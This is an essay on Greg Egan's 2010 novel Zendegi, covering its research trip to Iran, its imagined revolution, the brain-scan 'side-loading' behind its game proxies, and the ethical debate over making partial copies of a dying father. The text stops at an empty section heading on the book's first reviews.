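# Greg Egan's Zendegi: side-loading, partial copies of people and the ethics of proxies

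## The writing of the novel and its imagined Iran

*Zendegi* is a science fiction novel by the Australian writer Greg Egan, which Gollancz published in London in June 2010. The title is the Persian word for "life". The story takes place in Iran, first in 2012 and then in 2027 and 2028. Nasim Golestani, a scientist, builds video-game characters out of brain scans. Martin Seymour, a dying journalist, asks her for one modelled on himself to help raise his young son after his death. She can make only a partial copy of him, and much of the later story concerns whether such a copy can do a father's job and whether anyone ought to make one.

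Egan, born in Perth in 1961, writes hard science fiction, in which the science is meant to be rigorous. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Egan, Greg*, he took several years away from fiction to work as an advocate for refugees arriving in Australia, and began publishing stories again in 2007. Much of his earlier work takes for granted the upload, a complete copy of a person's mind running on a computer. In *Diaspora* (1997), for instance, uploaded people set off to explore other dimensions.

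*Zendegi* is set before any of that works. The characters have a connectome, a map of the connections between the nerve cells of a brain, but it is a composite of scans from many people and doesn't represent any one person. They also have proxies, software-controlled characters in a virtual world, which gamers would call non-player characters. The argument over the proxies is about moral status, meaning whether they can be wronged for their own sake. Someone who smashes a vase may wrong its owner but not the vase, whereas someone who beats a dog wrongs the dog. Nasim's proxies fall somewhere between an ordinary game character, which is presumably like the vase, and a complete upload, which would presumably have whatever moral status the original person has.

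### From first draft to publication

Egan started the book early in 2008. According to his *Iran Trip Diary* (2009), he already knew something about the country from Iranian refugees whom the Australian government had held for years in remote detention centres, and he had picked up some Farsi (Persian) from the friends he made among them. He had never travelled outside Australia, and he planned to stay at home and get the details right by reading. The Lonely Planet guide seems to have changed his mind. He was using it for the maps, but every time he looked up a hospital or a government building for a scene, he also found a hotel listed around the corner.

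Egan applied for a visa in June, wondering whether the authorities had kept the half-dozen polite letters he had sent them over the years, at Amnesty International's request, asking for the release of political prisoners. If they had, it made no difference. A worse problem came up in August, when a synopsis he had written for his British publisher leaked, despite its many warnings not to make it public before 2009. It mentioned that the novel's hero, a journalist, witnesses the fall of the Iranian regime. Amazon's German site put it online first, and several other sites copied it. The publisher sent Amazon a tamer version to replace the original, but Egan had to beg the other sites one by one. For a couple of months before the trip, the first Google result for his name together with "Iran" was still a cached fragment of the old text. Egan thought the danger was probably small, but he knew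 that Thailand had recently imprisoned the Australian author of a book that had sold seven copies, for insulting a member of the royal family.

Egan landed in Tehran on 15 October 2008, and nobody at the airport had looked him up. He also visited Esfahan, Yazd and Shiraz before flying out on the 28th.

The leak shows that Egan planned to include the revolution at least two months before he visited Iran. As far as the diary records, the visit mostly changed the book's geography. He had based the protest scenes partly on accounts of earlier demonstrations and chosen their locations from street maps, and many of those choices turned out to be absurd. Enqelab Square, a traditional place for protests, was a fenced-off construction site. Enqelab Avenue, where he had tentatively put a march, was obstructed by overpasses and bus stops along the median strip. He moved the first scene to Ferdowsi Square.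 Then he walked to the Majlis, the parliament, where another demonstration takes place in the book, and worked out a route that a crowd could follow from there. He didn't photograph the building because the law forbids it.

The novel contains other traces of the trip. Egan stayed in a hotel on Taleghani Avenue, the street of the former US Embassy with its political murals, and in the second chapter Martin drives down the avenue past the embassy walls.

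Iran was calm that October, and people talked freely to Egan. In the Esfahan part of his *Iran Trip Diary*, a bus passenger says that the Iranian people are good "but we have problems with the boss". A young man who wanted to practise his English spent five or six hours walking around the city with Egan. The young man loathed President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad and was resigned to seeing him re-elected the following year by whatever means that took.

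Egan's main worry about the book was whether anyone would believe that a pro-democracy movement could gain real traction in Iran as early as 2012. In June 2009 the authorities declared Ahmadinejad the winner of the presidential election with about 63 per cent of the vote, and huge crowds came out to protest. When Egan put the diary online that August, he noted that the demonstrations were as large as any he had imagined. He had drafted protest scenes before these events, though readers in 2010 could easily have taken the novel's uprising for a reworking of the news.

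### The plot

In Greg Egan's *Zendegi* (2010), Martin arrives in Tehran early in 2012 to cover parliamentary elections. The Guardian Council, which vets candidates, has disqualified more than two thousand of them, and the vote is a non-event. A few weeks later, in the second chapter, a bystander at a car crash films Hassan Jabari, a member of the council, with a transgender woman. The picture spreads from phone to phone, protests follow, and the regime falls. Martin meets an activist named Mahnoosh and stays in Iran.

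Nasim follows all this from the United States, where she has lived since the Iranian state executed her dissident father. In Egan's synopsis, she hopes to work on the Human Connectome Project, a plan to map the wiring of the human brain. When the government cancels the project's funding, she returns to Iran.

Fifteen years later Iran is a freer country, and Nasim runs Zendegi, a virtual-reality platform with millions of users and some dangerous competitors. To keep ahead of them she uses brain data to build more lifelike proxies, among them a Virtual Azimi with the skills of the national football captain. Martin and Mahnoosh have a six-year-old son, Javeed. Mahnoosh dies in a car accident, and Martin learns that he has cancer. He asks Nasim, his late wife's estranged second cousin, to make a proxy of him that Javeed can visit. Clerics and a group called the Cis-Humanist League denounce her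 work. The League objects to conscious software that cannot direct its own life. Nasim continues in secret. Martin tests the proxy himself and it fails, and after his death Nasim concludes that the League was right.

### What the setting does for the story

The brain-scanning plot doesn't require Iran. A dying father in Sydney could have made a similar request, though not quite the same one, because the society around his child would pass on something like his own outlook without anyone having to arrange it.

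Letson (2010), in *Russell Letson reviews Greg Egan*, describes Martin and Nasim as "expatriate and exile", and Egan reminds the reader from the start that Martin is a foreigner. After two months in the country his Farsi is still rudimentary, so when his neighbour Omar wakes him at two in the morning with news of the crash, Omar has to hand him a phone with a machine translation on it. Egan had similar trouble in Tehran, where he memorised everything he needed to say to a travel agent and she replied with something that was not in his script. In the Shiraz part of Egan's *Iran Trip Diary*, a man stops him to ask for directions, and he is pleased to have passed briefly as a local. But Martin knows that he will "always look foreign close up in good light", a line that T. S. Miller picks out in a review for Strange Horizons.

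The most important difference is one of values, and Egan introduces it in the second chapter. Omar is brave, generous and openly supports reform. He and Martin smuggle Jabari's companion, Shokouh, out of the hospital before the regime's fixers can reach her. On the way to her ward, Martin jokes about Omar acquiring a second wife, and Omar swears at him angrily. Omar is helping because the scandal will hurt the government, and he has no particular sympathy for her. Martin has just recalled that Ayatollah Khomeini issued a ruling in the 1980s permitting gender reassignment surgery, and he thinks Omar is probably to the right of the ayatollahs on this issue.

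I think that small scene helps justify a part of the book that can look like a detour through politics, because it separates the question of who governs Iran from the question of what Martin's friends believe. Omar's side wins the revolution, and fifteen years later he is still Martin's friend, but the change of government has not made them agree about how to bring up a boy. According to Strange Horizons, the different values of even his closest friends make Martin's wish for a proxy more urgent. Miller also wonders whether the wish is only about Javeed or also comes from Martin's own fear of death. The two motives are compatible, but if Martin mainly wanted to leave some trace of himself, he might settle for a good likeness. To teach his son his values, he needs a proxy that can judge unfamiliar situations and respond as he would have done, which is much harder to build.

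The Iran of 2027 is no longer a theocracy but remains devout, and the novelist David Maine, reviewing *Zendegi* for PopMatters, argues that this devoutness makes the setting suit the theme. In a country with influential clerics, a company that makes game characters has to deal with people who care a great deal whether those characters are conscious, even though many players never would.

Martin and Javeed's adventures in Zendegi draw on legends from the *Shahnameh*, the Persian national epic, which the poet Ferdowsi completed around 1010. Each player stands inside an enclosed sphere, wearing goggles and gloves, and walks on a treadmill while cameras track the player's movements. Letson points out that Martin uses these adventures to shape Javeed's character. Martin is therefore already doing part of his parenting in the virtual world before he falls ill, and he uses stories from his wife's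 culture because his own has little influence there. He takes this practice much further when he asks for a proxy.

One of the legends closely parallels the plot. The statue of Ferdowsi that Egan photographed in Tehran has the child Zal at its feet. In the poem, Zal's father abandons him on a mountain because he was born with white hair. Javeed has a lasting fear that his parents will abandon him. Logos con carne's *Egan* (2022), a reader's blog post on the novel, traces this fear to a childhood story Javeed took to heart. His mother's death makes the fear worse, and Martin knows that a second death will make it worse still.

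### The imagined revolution and the real one

Iran did hold a parliamentary election in 2012, but conservative factions took most of the seats and no uprising followed. The mass protests had come in 2009, three years before Egan's date, and the government had survived them.

Tens of thousands of Iranians protested in January 2026 over the collapse of the economy, and Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) describes what came next as the fiercest repression in decades. A US-Israeli strike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February, but the Islamic Republic is still in power in December under his son Mojtaba, who has not appeared in public since the attack, as Azizi (2026) notes in *Tehran Games*.

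The novel's second half opens in 2027, so its liberal Tehran is now more or less alternate history. Egan got a fair amount right. He expected large numbers of Iranians to take to the streets, and they have done so more than once. His forecast of the state's response was less accurate. On the drive to the hospital, Martin reasons that in a perfect police state every witness to the crash would already have vanished, but that Tehran is a very long way from Cold War East Berlin. He suspects that the intelligence service may not even have heard about the accident yet. The book's revolution depends on a government so slow that a single embarrassing picture can spread before it reacts.

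The government in the Reuters account acts much more quickly than the one in the novel. A 21-year-old engineering student spent days in jail for filming street protests in his home town. A young woman living in Istanbul learnt that intelligence officers had threatened to arrest her mother in Iran over the daughter's Instagram posts. Egan had worried that readers would not believe in the protesters, but the regime's willingness to give way to them is now the least believable part of his imagined Iran.

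## How side-loading works, from songbirds to Martin's proxy

The brain science in *Zendegi* starts with zebra finches. In 2012, while Martin is reporting from Tehran, Nasim is at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, building a computer simulation of the parts of a finch's brain that produce its song. She gets further than she expected. Letson points out that this research and her later job at Zendegi both require knowing how far a computer can imitate a living creature.

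### A song from many birds

A young male zebra finch has to learn to sing. He babbles at first and settles on an adult song by about three months old. Nasim has combined scans of thousands of finch brains into one model of the vocal pathways, and connected it to a software syrinx, an imitation of the organ birds sing with, so she can hear the result. Early versions babbled like a young finch. In a scene Egan put on his website, she plays the latest version through the computer's speakers and hears the rhythms of an adult bird for the first time. Someone called Mike mistakes it for a real bird and asks, annoyed, who took it out of the animal house.

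Nasim has a stricter check than how the model sounds to Mike. The model produces a virtual EEG, a simulated recording of the brain's electrical activity, which she compares with real recordings on file. It doesn't exactly match any of them, but its statistics all fall within the range for the population, and she thinks a neurobiologist couldn't have picked out the artificial trace.

For a model of this kind, that is the right result. Nasim can't simply have averaged the birds, because the nerve cells of two finches don't correspond one to one, and the average of a thousand different songs would be noise. The model has to work the way finch brains generally work and then sing a song of its own. It represents a plausible zebra finch that never existed, so it would have been no help to a breeder who wanted a particular bird back, with its old song.

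She doesn't entirely enjoy her success. In a line Miller quotes in Strange Horizons, she has the eerie feeling of having "stitched together something gruesome from the corpses of the birds".

### The human map

The Human Connectome Project (HCP), which lost its funding before Nasim went home to Iran, later revives without her. By 2027 it has published a first draft of its map, which combines scans of thousands of human brains. Miller describes the people who supplied them as volunteers, and presumably they were, but they were also dead. The brains came from organ donors, and Nasim thinks of a simulation made from them as a "digital mosaic of corpse brains". (The real Human Connectome Project, which the US National Institutes of Health began funding in 2010, scanned about 1,200 living young adults.)

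Nasim discovers that the HCP used none of her work. The project aimed to help neurologists diagnose disorders by comparing patients' scans with a reference map of normal brain wiring, and such a map doesn't need to run as a simulation. Nasim had always wanted a simulation that takes in signals and produces behaviour, and because the project's data are public, she can now try to build one herself.

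Nasim wants better proxies for Zendegi. The existing ones, the bit-players who fill out the crowd scenes, follow scripts that cover only what their writers thought of. A market trader may have a good answer for a player who asks the price of saffron, but probably not for one who bursts into tears. According to Logos con carne, the problem she sets out to solve is that unexpected input throws the scripts off, and a proxy that ran on a simulation of part of a human brain might cope with it.

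Like the finch, the composite model is limited because its abilities aren't those of any particular individual. In a line that Strange Horizons quotes, Nasim also gloomily reckons that most people would see no more future in a composite brain that could read Dickens than in a car that ran on Galvani's frogs' legs. Galvani was an eighteenth-century anatomist who made dead frogs' legs twitch with electricity.

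### Fitting the model to one person

Nasim uses side-loading to get from a general brain to a particular one. Reviewers disagree about whether she invents it. Simon Litten, writing for the Science Fiction and Fantasy Association of New Zealand, credits her with developing the technique, whereas in the account on Logos con carne she learns of it and then makes her breakthrough. The novel's wording favours the second version. Nate Caplan, a millionaire who later funds the work on Martin's proxy, explains the term and describes side-loading as an already named method, one among several. Nasim then uses it to make characters for Zendegi.

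Caplan defines side-loading, in Egan's words, as training a neural network "to mimic a particular organic brain", using a rich set of scans of that brain at work. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training it means adjusting the strengths of the connections until it does what its makers want. Caplan places side-loading midway between classic uploading and ordinary neural-network training. In classic uploading, scientists examine the brain's anatomy in microscopic detail and try to reproduce everything from that. In ordinary training, they have only the brain's sensory input and the visible behaviour, and they treat the brain itself as a black box. With side-loading, he says, "you get to peer inside the box", though you can't take it apart.

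In outline, Nasim begins with the general model, which already has the layout of a human brain. She scans a living person with MRI while they look at, remember or imagine something, then gives the model the equivalent input and compares its activity with the scan. At first the two differ, because the model is still a composite of other people. The training procedure adjusts the model's connections slightly to reduce the difference, and she repeats the process with further tasks until the match is close enough. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, describes this as fine-tuning, the term AI developers use for training a general model further on specialised examples. The commenter also thinks it may be a more practical route than uploading in the near future.

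Scans are much harder to collect than recordings of what a person says and does, but they could capture differences that the recordings miss. Two fathers might both say "never mind" when a child breaks a cup, though one doesn't mind and the other is hiding his anger. A network trained only on their words couldn't distinguish them. Scans could reveal the difference, which might matter a lot when the child later breaks something expensive.

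But a scan shows limited detail. Today's MRI machines track brain activity through changes in blood flow, and each point in the image covers many thousands of nerve cells. Even if Egan's machines of 2027 do better, a huge number of different wirings could produce the same images. The general model rules out most of them in advance, because the person's wiring must at least be that of a human brain.

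An upload would copy whatever the brain's physical structure stores, including memories of a childhood holiday that the person hasn't thought about for forty years, and nobody would have to decide beforehand which parts were important. Side-loading can pick up only what the person does in the scanner. If Martin never thinks about his grandmother in there, the scans contain nothing direct about her, and the connections that might have held his memories of her will stay more or less as the donors' data left them. The composite therefore fills the gaps in a side-loaded model, and will produce some response if a conversation reaches one.

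Side-loading does have practical advantages over uploading. Litten mentions that it takes less computing power. It also leaves the subject alive and unharmed.

### Virtual Azimi

Ashkan Azimi, the captain of Iran's national football team, lies in the MRI scanner and replays matches in his head. He can't play football in the scanner, but imagining it is a reasonable substitute because picturing a movement uses many of the same brain areas as making it. Nasim fits the model to his scans to create Virtual Azimi, a proxy that fans can play alongside or against, and it is a huge success for Zendegi.

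Makers of ordinary sports games have long filmed athletes to build a library of their moves. Nasim is trying to copy the motor control that produces those moves. If she succeeds, Virtual Azimi can respond to a pass the real Azimi never received, roughly as he would have.

By Caplan's account of the method, Nasim has adjusted a model until its activity resembles Azimi's on the tasks she gave him. The model could do this with neural pathways different from his, so Strange Horizons goes too far in saying that the proxy has his motor skills because the exact pathways came out of his brain, though the difference doesn't matter for a football game.

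Miller is right, though, to stress that Azimi's personality is not copied. The legal agreements restrict what Nasim may copy, but even with Azimi's full permission she could have copied only his football skills, because the technology is nowhere near copying a whole mind.

Football also suits the method unusually well. The matches Azimi replays are samples of what the proxy will do. Anyone who follows the team can see whether Virtual Azimi plays like the captain, and an occasional misplaced pass doesn't make it less like him, since he misplaces some too. What the donors contributed to the rest of the model hardly matters, because people won't rely on Virtual Azimi for things like advice about their children.

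### Making Virtual Martin

Martin is about sixty when he learns that he is dying. He asks Nasim for a proxy that can "live in Zendegi and help raise my son". He hopes it will give Javeed some guidance and pass on some of his own way of seeing things, and he becomes fixed on the idea that he could die in peace if he had it. He isn't asking for immortality. He understands that the proxy won't truly replace him, and he doesn't expect Javeed to believe that his father has moved into the computer. The proxy would meet Javeed only inside Zendegi, where father and son already play together, so other people would have to feed Javeed and get him to school.

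The proxy has to do less than a father would, but it still can't be generic. A composite of several thousand donors might make a pleasant virtual companion for Martin's son, but Martin wants his son to hear what Martin would have said.

Martin has some experience of bad copies. In the first chapter he tries to digitise his record collection before leaving Australia, with disastrous results, and on the plane to Iran a passenger named Haroun explains why the files sound so bad. Automatic processes make it easy to forget how much care a good copy takes. "With time and patience, everything could be preserved," Haroun says, but he adds that no one really has the patience, though fifteen years later Martin has plenty of it and is short of time instead.

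Nasim scans Martin in the MRI machine while prompting him with images and memories. She gives the model the same prompts and adjusts it to bring its responses closer to his. The procedure is the same as Azimi's, with different material. She works in secret because clerics and the Cis-Humanist League are already attacking the company over its proxies.

The problem is the different material used in Martin's scans. When Azimi replays a match in his mind, he is imagining the same task his proxy will perform, but Martin is not bringing up a child when he looks at a picture. His memories of Javeed are closer to his proxy's task, but they are of a small boy who had two parents and then one. The proxy would start work after Martin's death, with a boy who had lost both, and continue as the boy turned nine and then thirteen. Martin has never been in that situation and never can be. He can imagine it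 in the scanner, as Azimi imagines football, but Azimi draws on thousands of hours of practice.

Nasim, for her part, is confident that Virtual Azimi has no consciousness and much less confident about what she is making now.

### The test

As Martin's health gets worse, Nasim arranges a session in which he can judge the proxy for himself. He enters Zendegi using Javeed's avatar, so Virtual Martin takes him for his son. According to the account on Logos con carne, he then misbehaves on purpose to see how the proxy will handle it. It overreacts, and Martin is appalled and concludes that it isn't fit to be left with Javeed.

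Martin's test was sensible. By pretending to be Javeed, he could see how the proxy would treat the boy. If he had come as himself, he would have learned only how it talks to a grown man. He also chose the kind of moment that shows a parent's values, because it is easy to be a good father for ten minutes to a boy who is behaving well.

Martin judged the proxy on only one session, however, and he was very sick and pretending to be a child at the time. Real fathers also overreact, and a perfect copy of Martin would lose its temper as often as he does, so the outburst doesn't prove that the proxy was a poor likeness. But Martin had to decide whether to leave his son in its company, and for that purpose an accurate copy of his worst moments would have been no better than an inaccurate one.

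A father who has shouted at his son can notice the boy's face, feel ashamed and apologise at bedtime. Those abilities are separate from whatever made him shout, so a partial mind could have the temper without them. Side-loading offers no guarantee against this. Nasim can see how closely the model matches Martin on the prompts she has used, but she can't tell from a good score which of his abilities the prompts left out. A proxy with nine tenths of Martin in it might be a much worse father than that fraction suggests, if the missing tenth is the part that restrains his temper.

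Errors also matter more here than they do in football. A sports game would do very well if its characters responded acceptably 98 times out of 100. But if Virtual Martin did so in 98 conversations out of 100 and Javeed visited twice a week, then about twice a year the proxy of his dead father would turn on him or say something his father would never have said. Javeed is already afraid that his parents will abandon him, and he couldn't be expected to understand that gaps in the training data were the cause.

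Nasim could presumably have repaired this fault by scanning Martin again while he imagined Javeed misbehaving in that way, then adjusting the model to match. But that would have covered only one kind of misbehaviour, and Javeed would have invented others. Each repair would also have needed more scans of Martin, whose health was failing.

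## What the novel argues about partial minds

When Martin, disguised as Javeed, misbehaved to test the proxy, it overreacted, and that was reason enough to keep it away from the boy. But the test has little bearing on whether Nasim wronged the proxy by making it. If Virtual Martin had been patient and funny in every session but wretched whenever Javeed went home, it would have made a fine father, and Nasim would still have been to blame for its misery. If it had overreacted just as badly but felt nothing, she would have wasted a lot of Caplan's money and some of Martin's last months, but she would not have wronged the proxy.

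Letson places the novel in the gap between "can-we and should-we". Martin's request raises both questions at once, but answering one doesn't settle the other.

### The clerics, the League and Caplan

Egan's synopsis mentions a growing controversy over the "nature and rights" of the proxies, and the people who object to the proxies disagree with each other about both.

Iran's clerics denounce Virtual Azimi, a proxy that plays football, as "an affront to God and human dignity". Nasim is sure that the proxy isn't conscious, but the clerics' objection doesn't depend on whether it is, because they see the wrong as done to God and human beings. Forging a signature similarly wrongs the person whose name is forged. A complete upload would presumably offend the clerics even more, so Nasim couldn't answer them by building better proxies.

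The Cis-Humanist League is concerned for the software itself if it is conscious but "lacks the ability to control its own destiny". According to Publishers Weekly's summary, activists attack Nasim for creating and enslaving conscious entities. Slavery is wrong however complete the slave's mind is, so the League should object just as much to a full upload of Martin if the company owned it and could switch it off. It should not object to Virtual Azimi if Nasim is right that it isn't conscious.

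Virtual Martin is much harder to defend against the League's criticism. If it is conscious, its life will consist of visits from one boy. It can't take up other work or leave Zendegi, and if Javeed loses interest at fourteen, there may be no reason to run it again. Babies can't control their destinies either, but their parents expect them to gain that control as they grow up, and Nasim has no such plan for the proxy.

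When Nasim first receives funding for the work, Caplan, who is paying for it, asks whether she is prepared to "put your botched creation out of its misery" if it goes wrong, in an exchange quoted in Strange Horizons. People usually say this about injured animals, so Caplan already assumes that the proxy might suffer. He doesn't suggest asking the proxy whether it wants to go on existing, though one with enough of a mind to be miserable may also have a view on that.

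Caplan wants a complete copy of himself. *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, an online discussion post about the novel's satire, reproduces the scene in which Caplan introduces himself to Nasim. He offers her half a million dollars because he wants to be the first person she uploads once she can scan whole brains in full detail. A reviewer quoted in the post thinks readers are supposed to contrast his goal of personal survival with Martin's goal of bringing up his son. A partial copy would be no use to Caplan, whereas Martin might settle for one that had forgotten his school days. Caplan also wants to go first only when Nasim has "got the bugs ironed out", which in practice means that other people would be exposed to the bugs before him. He is partly a figure of fun, but he insists on completeness from the start, and Nasim eventually adopts the same standard.

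### Nasim's verdict

After Martin's death Nasim decides that the League was right. She still thinks it a noble goal to upload a complete person so that they can escape death. It is not noble, she thinks, "to squeeze some abridged, mutilated person through the first available aperture". That is a verdict and not a worked-out proof, but the argument behind it must run roughly like this:

1. Side-loading can give the proxy only some of Martin's mind.
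2. That may be enough to make the proxy conscious, so that things can go well or badly for it.
3. If it is conscious, it is a damaged person, and whoever made it is responsible for the damage.
4. Neither Martin's peace of mind nor Javeed's need for a father justifies doing that to anyone.
5. So Nasim should stop making such proxies, and anyone who wants to put a human being into a computer should wait until they can copy all of that person.

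Nasim never finds out whether Virtual Martin was conscious, so she argues from the risk that he was, which seems reasonable. A hunter who thinks that something moving in the bushes may well be a person shouldn't shoot, even if it turns out to be a deer. With the phrase "first available aperture", Nasim also implies that she acted in haste, because Martin was dying and she used the tool she had.

Maine treats Martin's ruined record collection as a small example of the novel's theme, and finds the story's moral core in the limits of digital reproduction. The records illustrate well how much a copy can lose. They are less helpful for understanding Nasim's verdict, because a bad transfer of an LP may annoy its owner but can't hurt the copy.

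The novel's last line, which Logos con carne quotes, states Nasim's new position as a rule: "If you want to make it human, make it whole." The blog's author reads it mainly as an engineering point, that the brain works as a whole, so part of one isn't enough. Coming after a word like "mutilated", the line also reads as a moral rule that anyone who makes a human being owes it all of its parts.

The rule may be Egan's own opinion, and his interviews give this reading some support. In a 1998 interview with Marisa O'Keeffe, he worried that people might create conscious software before they knew it and make it suffer a lot. His example of early conscious software was a simulated lizard. He said it would be a horrible irony if laboratories replaced animal experiments with simulations that felt as much pain as any rat.

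Egan was still worried about this shortly before *Zendegi* came out. In remarks to the website Keeping The Door, reprinted in io9's *Greg Egan Talks Upcoming Books And The Potential Downsides Of Artificial Intelligence*, he hoped that people would proceed "slowly and carefully". He said the conscious software in his earlier near-future stories was usually a direct copy of a human mind, so it was more a matter of people migrating from their bodies than of creating a new form of intelligence. He found it incredibly daunting to create an entirely new kind that was happy with its place in the world. Virtual Martin falls between the two, because it has too little of Martin to count as a migration but too much of him to be an entirely new kind of mind.

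Egan also seems to share Nasim's approval of complete uploading, at least in the long run. He told David Conyers in a 2009 interview that if humanity flourished for ten thousand years, it would be absurd to imagine that people would never make themselves as robust as uploads. But the fear he states in these interviews is of suffering, and a simulated lizard could suffer even if it had everything a lizard ought to have. "Make it whole" demands more than preventing suffering, so it is safer to attribute that demand to the novel than to Egan.

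### What exactly would be wrong

People with brain injuries also lack abilities they once had. In another 2009 interview, with Russell Blackford, Egan described a documentary about a man who developed amnesia at 37 and remembered nothing of the people who had known him all his life. The film-makers asked the philosopher Mary Warnock whether he was still the same person. She said there was no right answer, and Egan agreed. But presumably nobody who watched the film concluded that doctors could now experiment on the man. If Virtual Martin is conscious, its missing parts don't reduce what Nasim owes it either, which makes switching it off harder to justify.

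So the objection must be to making such a mind on purpose. Nobody deliberately gave the man in the documentary amnesia, but a surgeon who removed a healthy man's memories to make him a more convenient companion would go to prison. Nasim knows before she starts that her proxy will have large parts missing.

Unlike the surgeon's victim, Virtual Martin never had memories to lose. If Nasim had waited for better technology, Martin would have died unscanned and this proxy would not have existed. Derek Parfit called this kind of puzzle the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It is hard to say that an act harms someone who would not otherwise have existed, as long as that person's life is worth living.

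Nasim could reply that the proxy's life was worse than no life. That may be true, but one angry outburst is poor evidence for it. She could also say that it can be wrong to create someone even if that person has no grounds for complaint. Egan seems to accept something like this about human cloning. In a 1998 interview with Carlos Pavón, he said that cloning people ought to be illegal, partly because nobody could predict what medical complications the clones might face later in life. Like the proxy, a clone with a weak heart would not otherwise have existed, but Egan still counts such problems as a reason against creating one.

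The puzzle is less of a problem for the League, because once the proxy exists, Nasim can treat it well or badly. If she confines it to a game or deletes it after a bad session, she harms it in the ordinary way, because she could have treated the same proxy better, and we can see this without comparing its life with never having lived.

If suffering is all that matters, as Egan's interviews might suggest, then completeness is largely irrelevant. A complete upload of Martin would remember Mahnoosh's death and know that he could never again put his son to bed. He might well suffer more than a partial copy with no memory of her. Nasim could try to leave out the capacity for grief as a kindness, but the rule at the end of the novel would require her to put it back. The rule still has some merit, because the gaps that could leave the proxy's temper unrestrained could also leave its fear unrestrained,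 and the proxy might be unable to tell anyone.

Dependence on other people doesn't clearly separate the two cases either, because a complete upload would also depend on whoever paid for the computers. But he could argue with them, refuse to perform or ask for a lawyer, and a partial mind might be unable to want any of those things. The most defensible version of Nasim's and the League's objection may be that she makes somebody for a job, out of only the pieces the job requires, so that he can't refuse it. In this version the missing parts matter a great deal, but nothing insulting follows about people with brain injuries, since nobody built them for a purpose. The objection doesn't fully resolve Parfit's puzzle, because a proxy that loved its work and could imagine no other would have nothing to complain about. Some readers will find that reassuring, and others will think it the worst thing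 about the idea.

### Between Azimi and Martin

Nasim doesn't have to decide exactly where consciousness begins, because Virtual Azimi and Virtual Martin are so far apart. But a games company would have good reasons to build proxies that fall between them. Fans might enjoy a Virtual Azimi who got angry after a foul, and like him more if he remembered last week's match and wanted revenge, and still more if he worried about losing his place in the team. Each change would modestly improve the product, and it is hard to say which one should have led someone to alert the League.

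Scans can't show whether a proxy feels anything, because a model might match them closely without feeling. It may be more useful to ask whether the proxy could do its job without caring about anything. Virtual Azimi has to get a ball past a defender, and can probably do that without minding whether it ever plays again. Virtual Martin has to regard Javeed as its son and respond to his sulks and lies as Martin would. In fitting it to Martin's scans, Nasim may also be copying some of whatever goes on in Martin when he cares about Javeed.

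The better Nasim's proxy gets at a father's work, the more likely it is that she is making someone she has no right to use in this way. But a proxy simple enough to make with a clear conscience would probably be no good to Javeed. A defender of the project could say that competence may not require feeling, so a proxy could give a boy good advice and feel nothing. That may be true of some software, but Nasim is fitting her model to a brain that has both, and she has no way of checking which of the two the model has reproduced.

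### Chiang's digients

Miller's review for Strange Horizons covers both *Zendegi* and Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), a novella about software creatures called digients. A company breeds them with an artificial "genomic engine" and sells them as pets in a virtual world. When the fashion passes, a few people keep raising them for years. Miller points out that Chiang leaves unclear whether digients are more like brilliant apes, very young children or mentally disabled adults, and people owe different things to each.

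A digient isn't a copy of anyone, so although it may be less capable than a human being, nobody can point to a part that has gone missing. Its owners therefore couldn't follow Nasim's rule to "make it whole", which makes sense only because Martin's proxy can be compared with Martin himself.

Miller finds Egan's proxies more like ghosts than puppies, and thinks they raise ethical questions absent from Chiang because they were "in some way and at some point, actually human". This is slightly too strong, because the donors and Martin were human but no one has ever been the composite. The human source still matters, though. When one of Chiang's digients says "tringle" for "triangle", a sceptic could attribute it to clever programming with no feeling behind it. That is harder to argue about Virtual Martin, because Nasim modelled it on the human brain, which does produce feelings.

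Because the proxy is built from data on human brains, the wishes of the people who supplied the data also matter. Martin agreed to the scans and knew what they were for, but the brain donors presumably never imagined that their brains would be used to make a proxy of somebody's father.

Chiang's story is about people raising software, whereas the software in Egan's novel is supposed to raise a child. Ana, a former zookeeper who raises digients, comes to believe that the common sense a person gains from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to teach. This is slow, but it gives the digients a chance to grow into running their own lives. Their owners even have to consider seriously whether the digients may decide for themselves to let a company sell copies of them for sex. Martin doesn't have twenty years, and he needs a proxy that is ready to look after a child's upbringing when he dies.

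### Two objections to the ending

Nigel Seel, reviewing the novel for ScienceFiction.com, called the closing rule "both too restrictive and too woolly". Taken literally, it might rule out proxies that look harmless, such as one Nasim could have made with Martin's voice and laugh that only told Javeed stories from the *Shahnameh*. An admirer of the ending could reply that the rule applies only to people who want to "make it human", and a storyteller needn't be human, but this reply depends on the word "human", which is also vague.

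"Whole" isn't much clearer. Egan told O'Keeffe that the scanning technique in his earlier novel *Permutation City* (1994) meant mapping a person's entire brain, and preferably the body too. Even a perfect scan of Martin at sixty would leave out most of what he had known at twenty. But a vague rule can still decide clear cases. Nobody can say exactly what speed is too fast for an icy road, yet courts still convict people of driving too fast on one. A proxy that Nasim built from one sick man's responses to pictures and memories is clearly not whole.

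Seel also thought Egan would have written a better novel if he had addressed the fierce protests such technology would cause, instead of just rejecting it. Litten similarly found the book's ethical arguments superficial. The most specific complaint comes from Chris Hibbert, who argues in a 2011 review for the libertarian science fiction newsletter *Prometheus* that the interesting conflicts become moot because Virtual Martin isn't up to the job. The company can pacify the protesters by promising to keep its proxies very simple, and Nasim doesn't have to grapple with how conscious they might become. Hibbert is more disappointed because *Permutation City* had directly discussed what rights a partly aware being should have.

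Hibbert goes too far when he says that the proxies never become advanced enough for their rights to be a serious question. Nasim takes the question seriously, and her verdict would apply equally to a proxy that had passed Martin's test. But Egan never makes her apply it to one, and this weakens the argument. Such an ending would have been much harder to write. If Virtual Martin had been kind and steady, and Javeed had loved him, Nasim would have had to explain to an orphan that his second father was a mistake, and perhaps decide whether to switch that father off.

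Hibbert also points out, correctly, that nothing in the ending prevents another developer from taking the same step later. The brain data are public, Caplan presumably still has money, and so do Zendegi's competitors. This doesn't make Nasim's judgement wrong, just as a doctor isn't wrong to refuse an unethical experiment that another clinic will carry out. But protecting any proxies other than her own would take a law, or at least an agreement among the companies.

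## Reception since 2010 and the later use of the term

Seel and Hibbert objected to the ending on ethical grounds. Most early reviewers cared more about whether Egan had written a good novel about ordinary people, which he was not known for. In *Zendegi, Greg Egan*, Christian Sauvé describes the author's two previous novels, *Schild's Ladder* and *Incandescence*, as nearly incomprehensible even for seasoned readers of hard science fiction.

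### The first reviews

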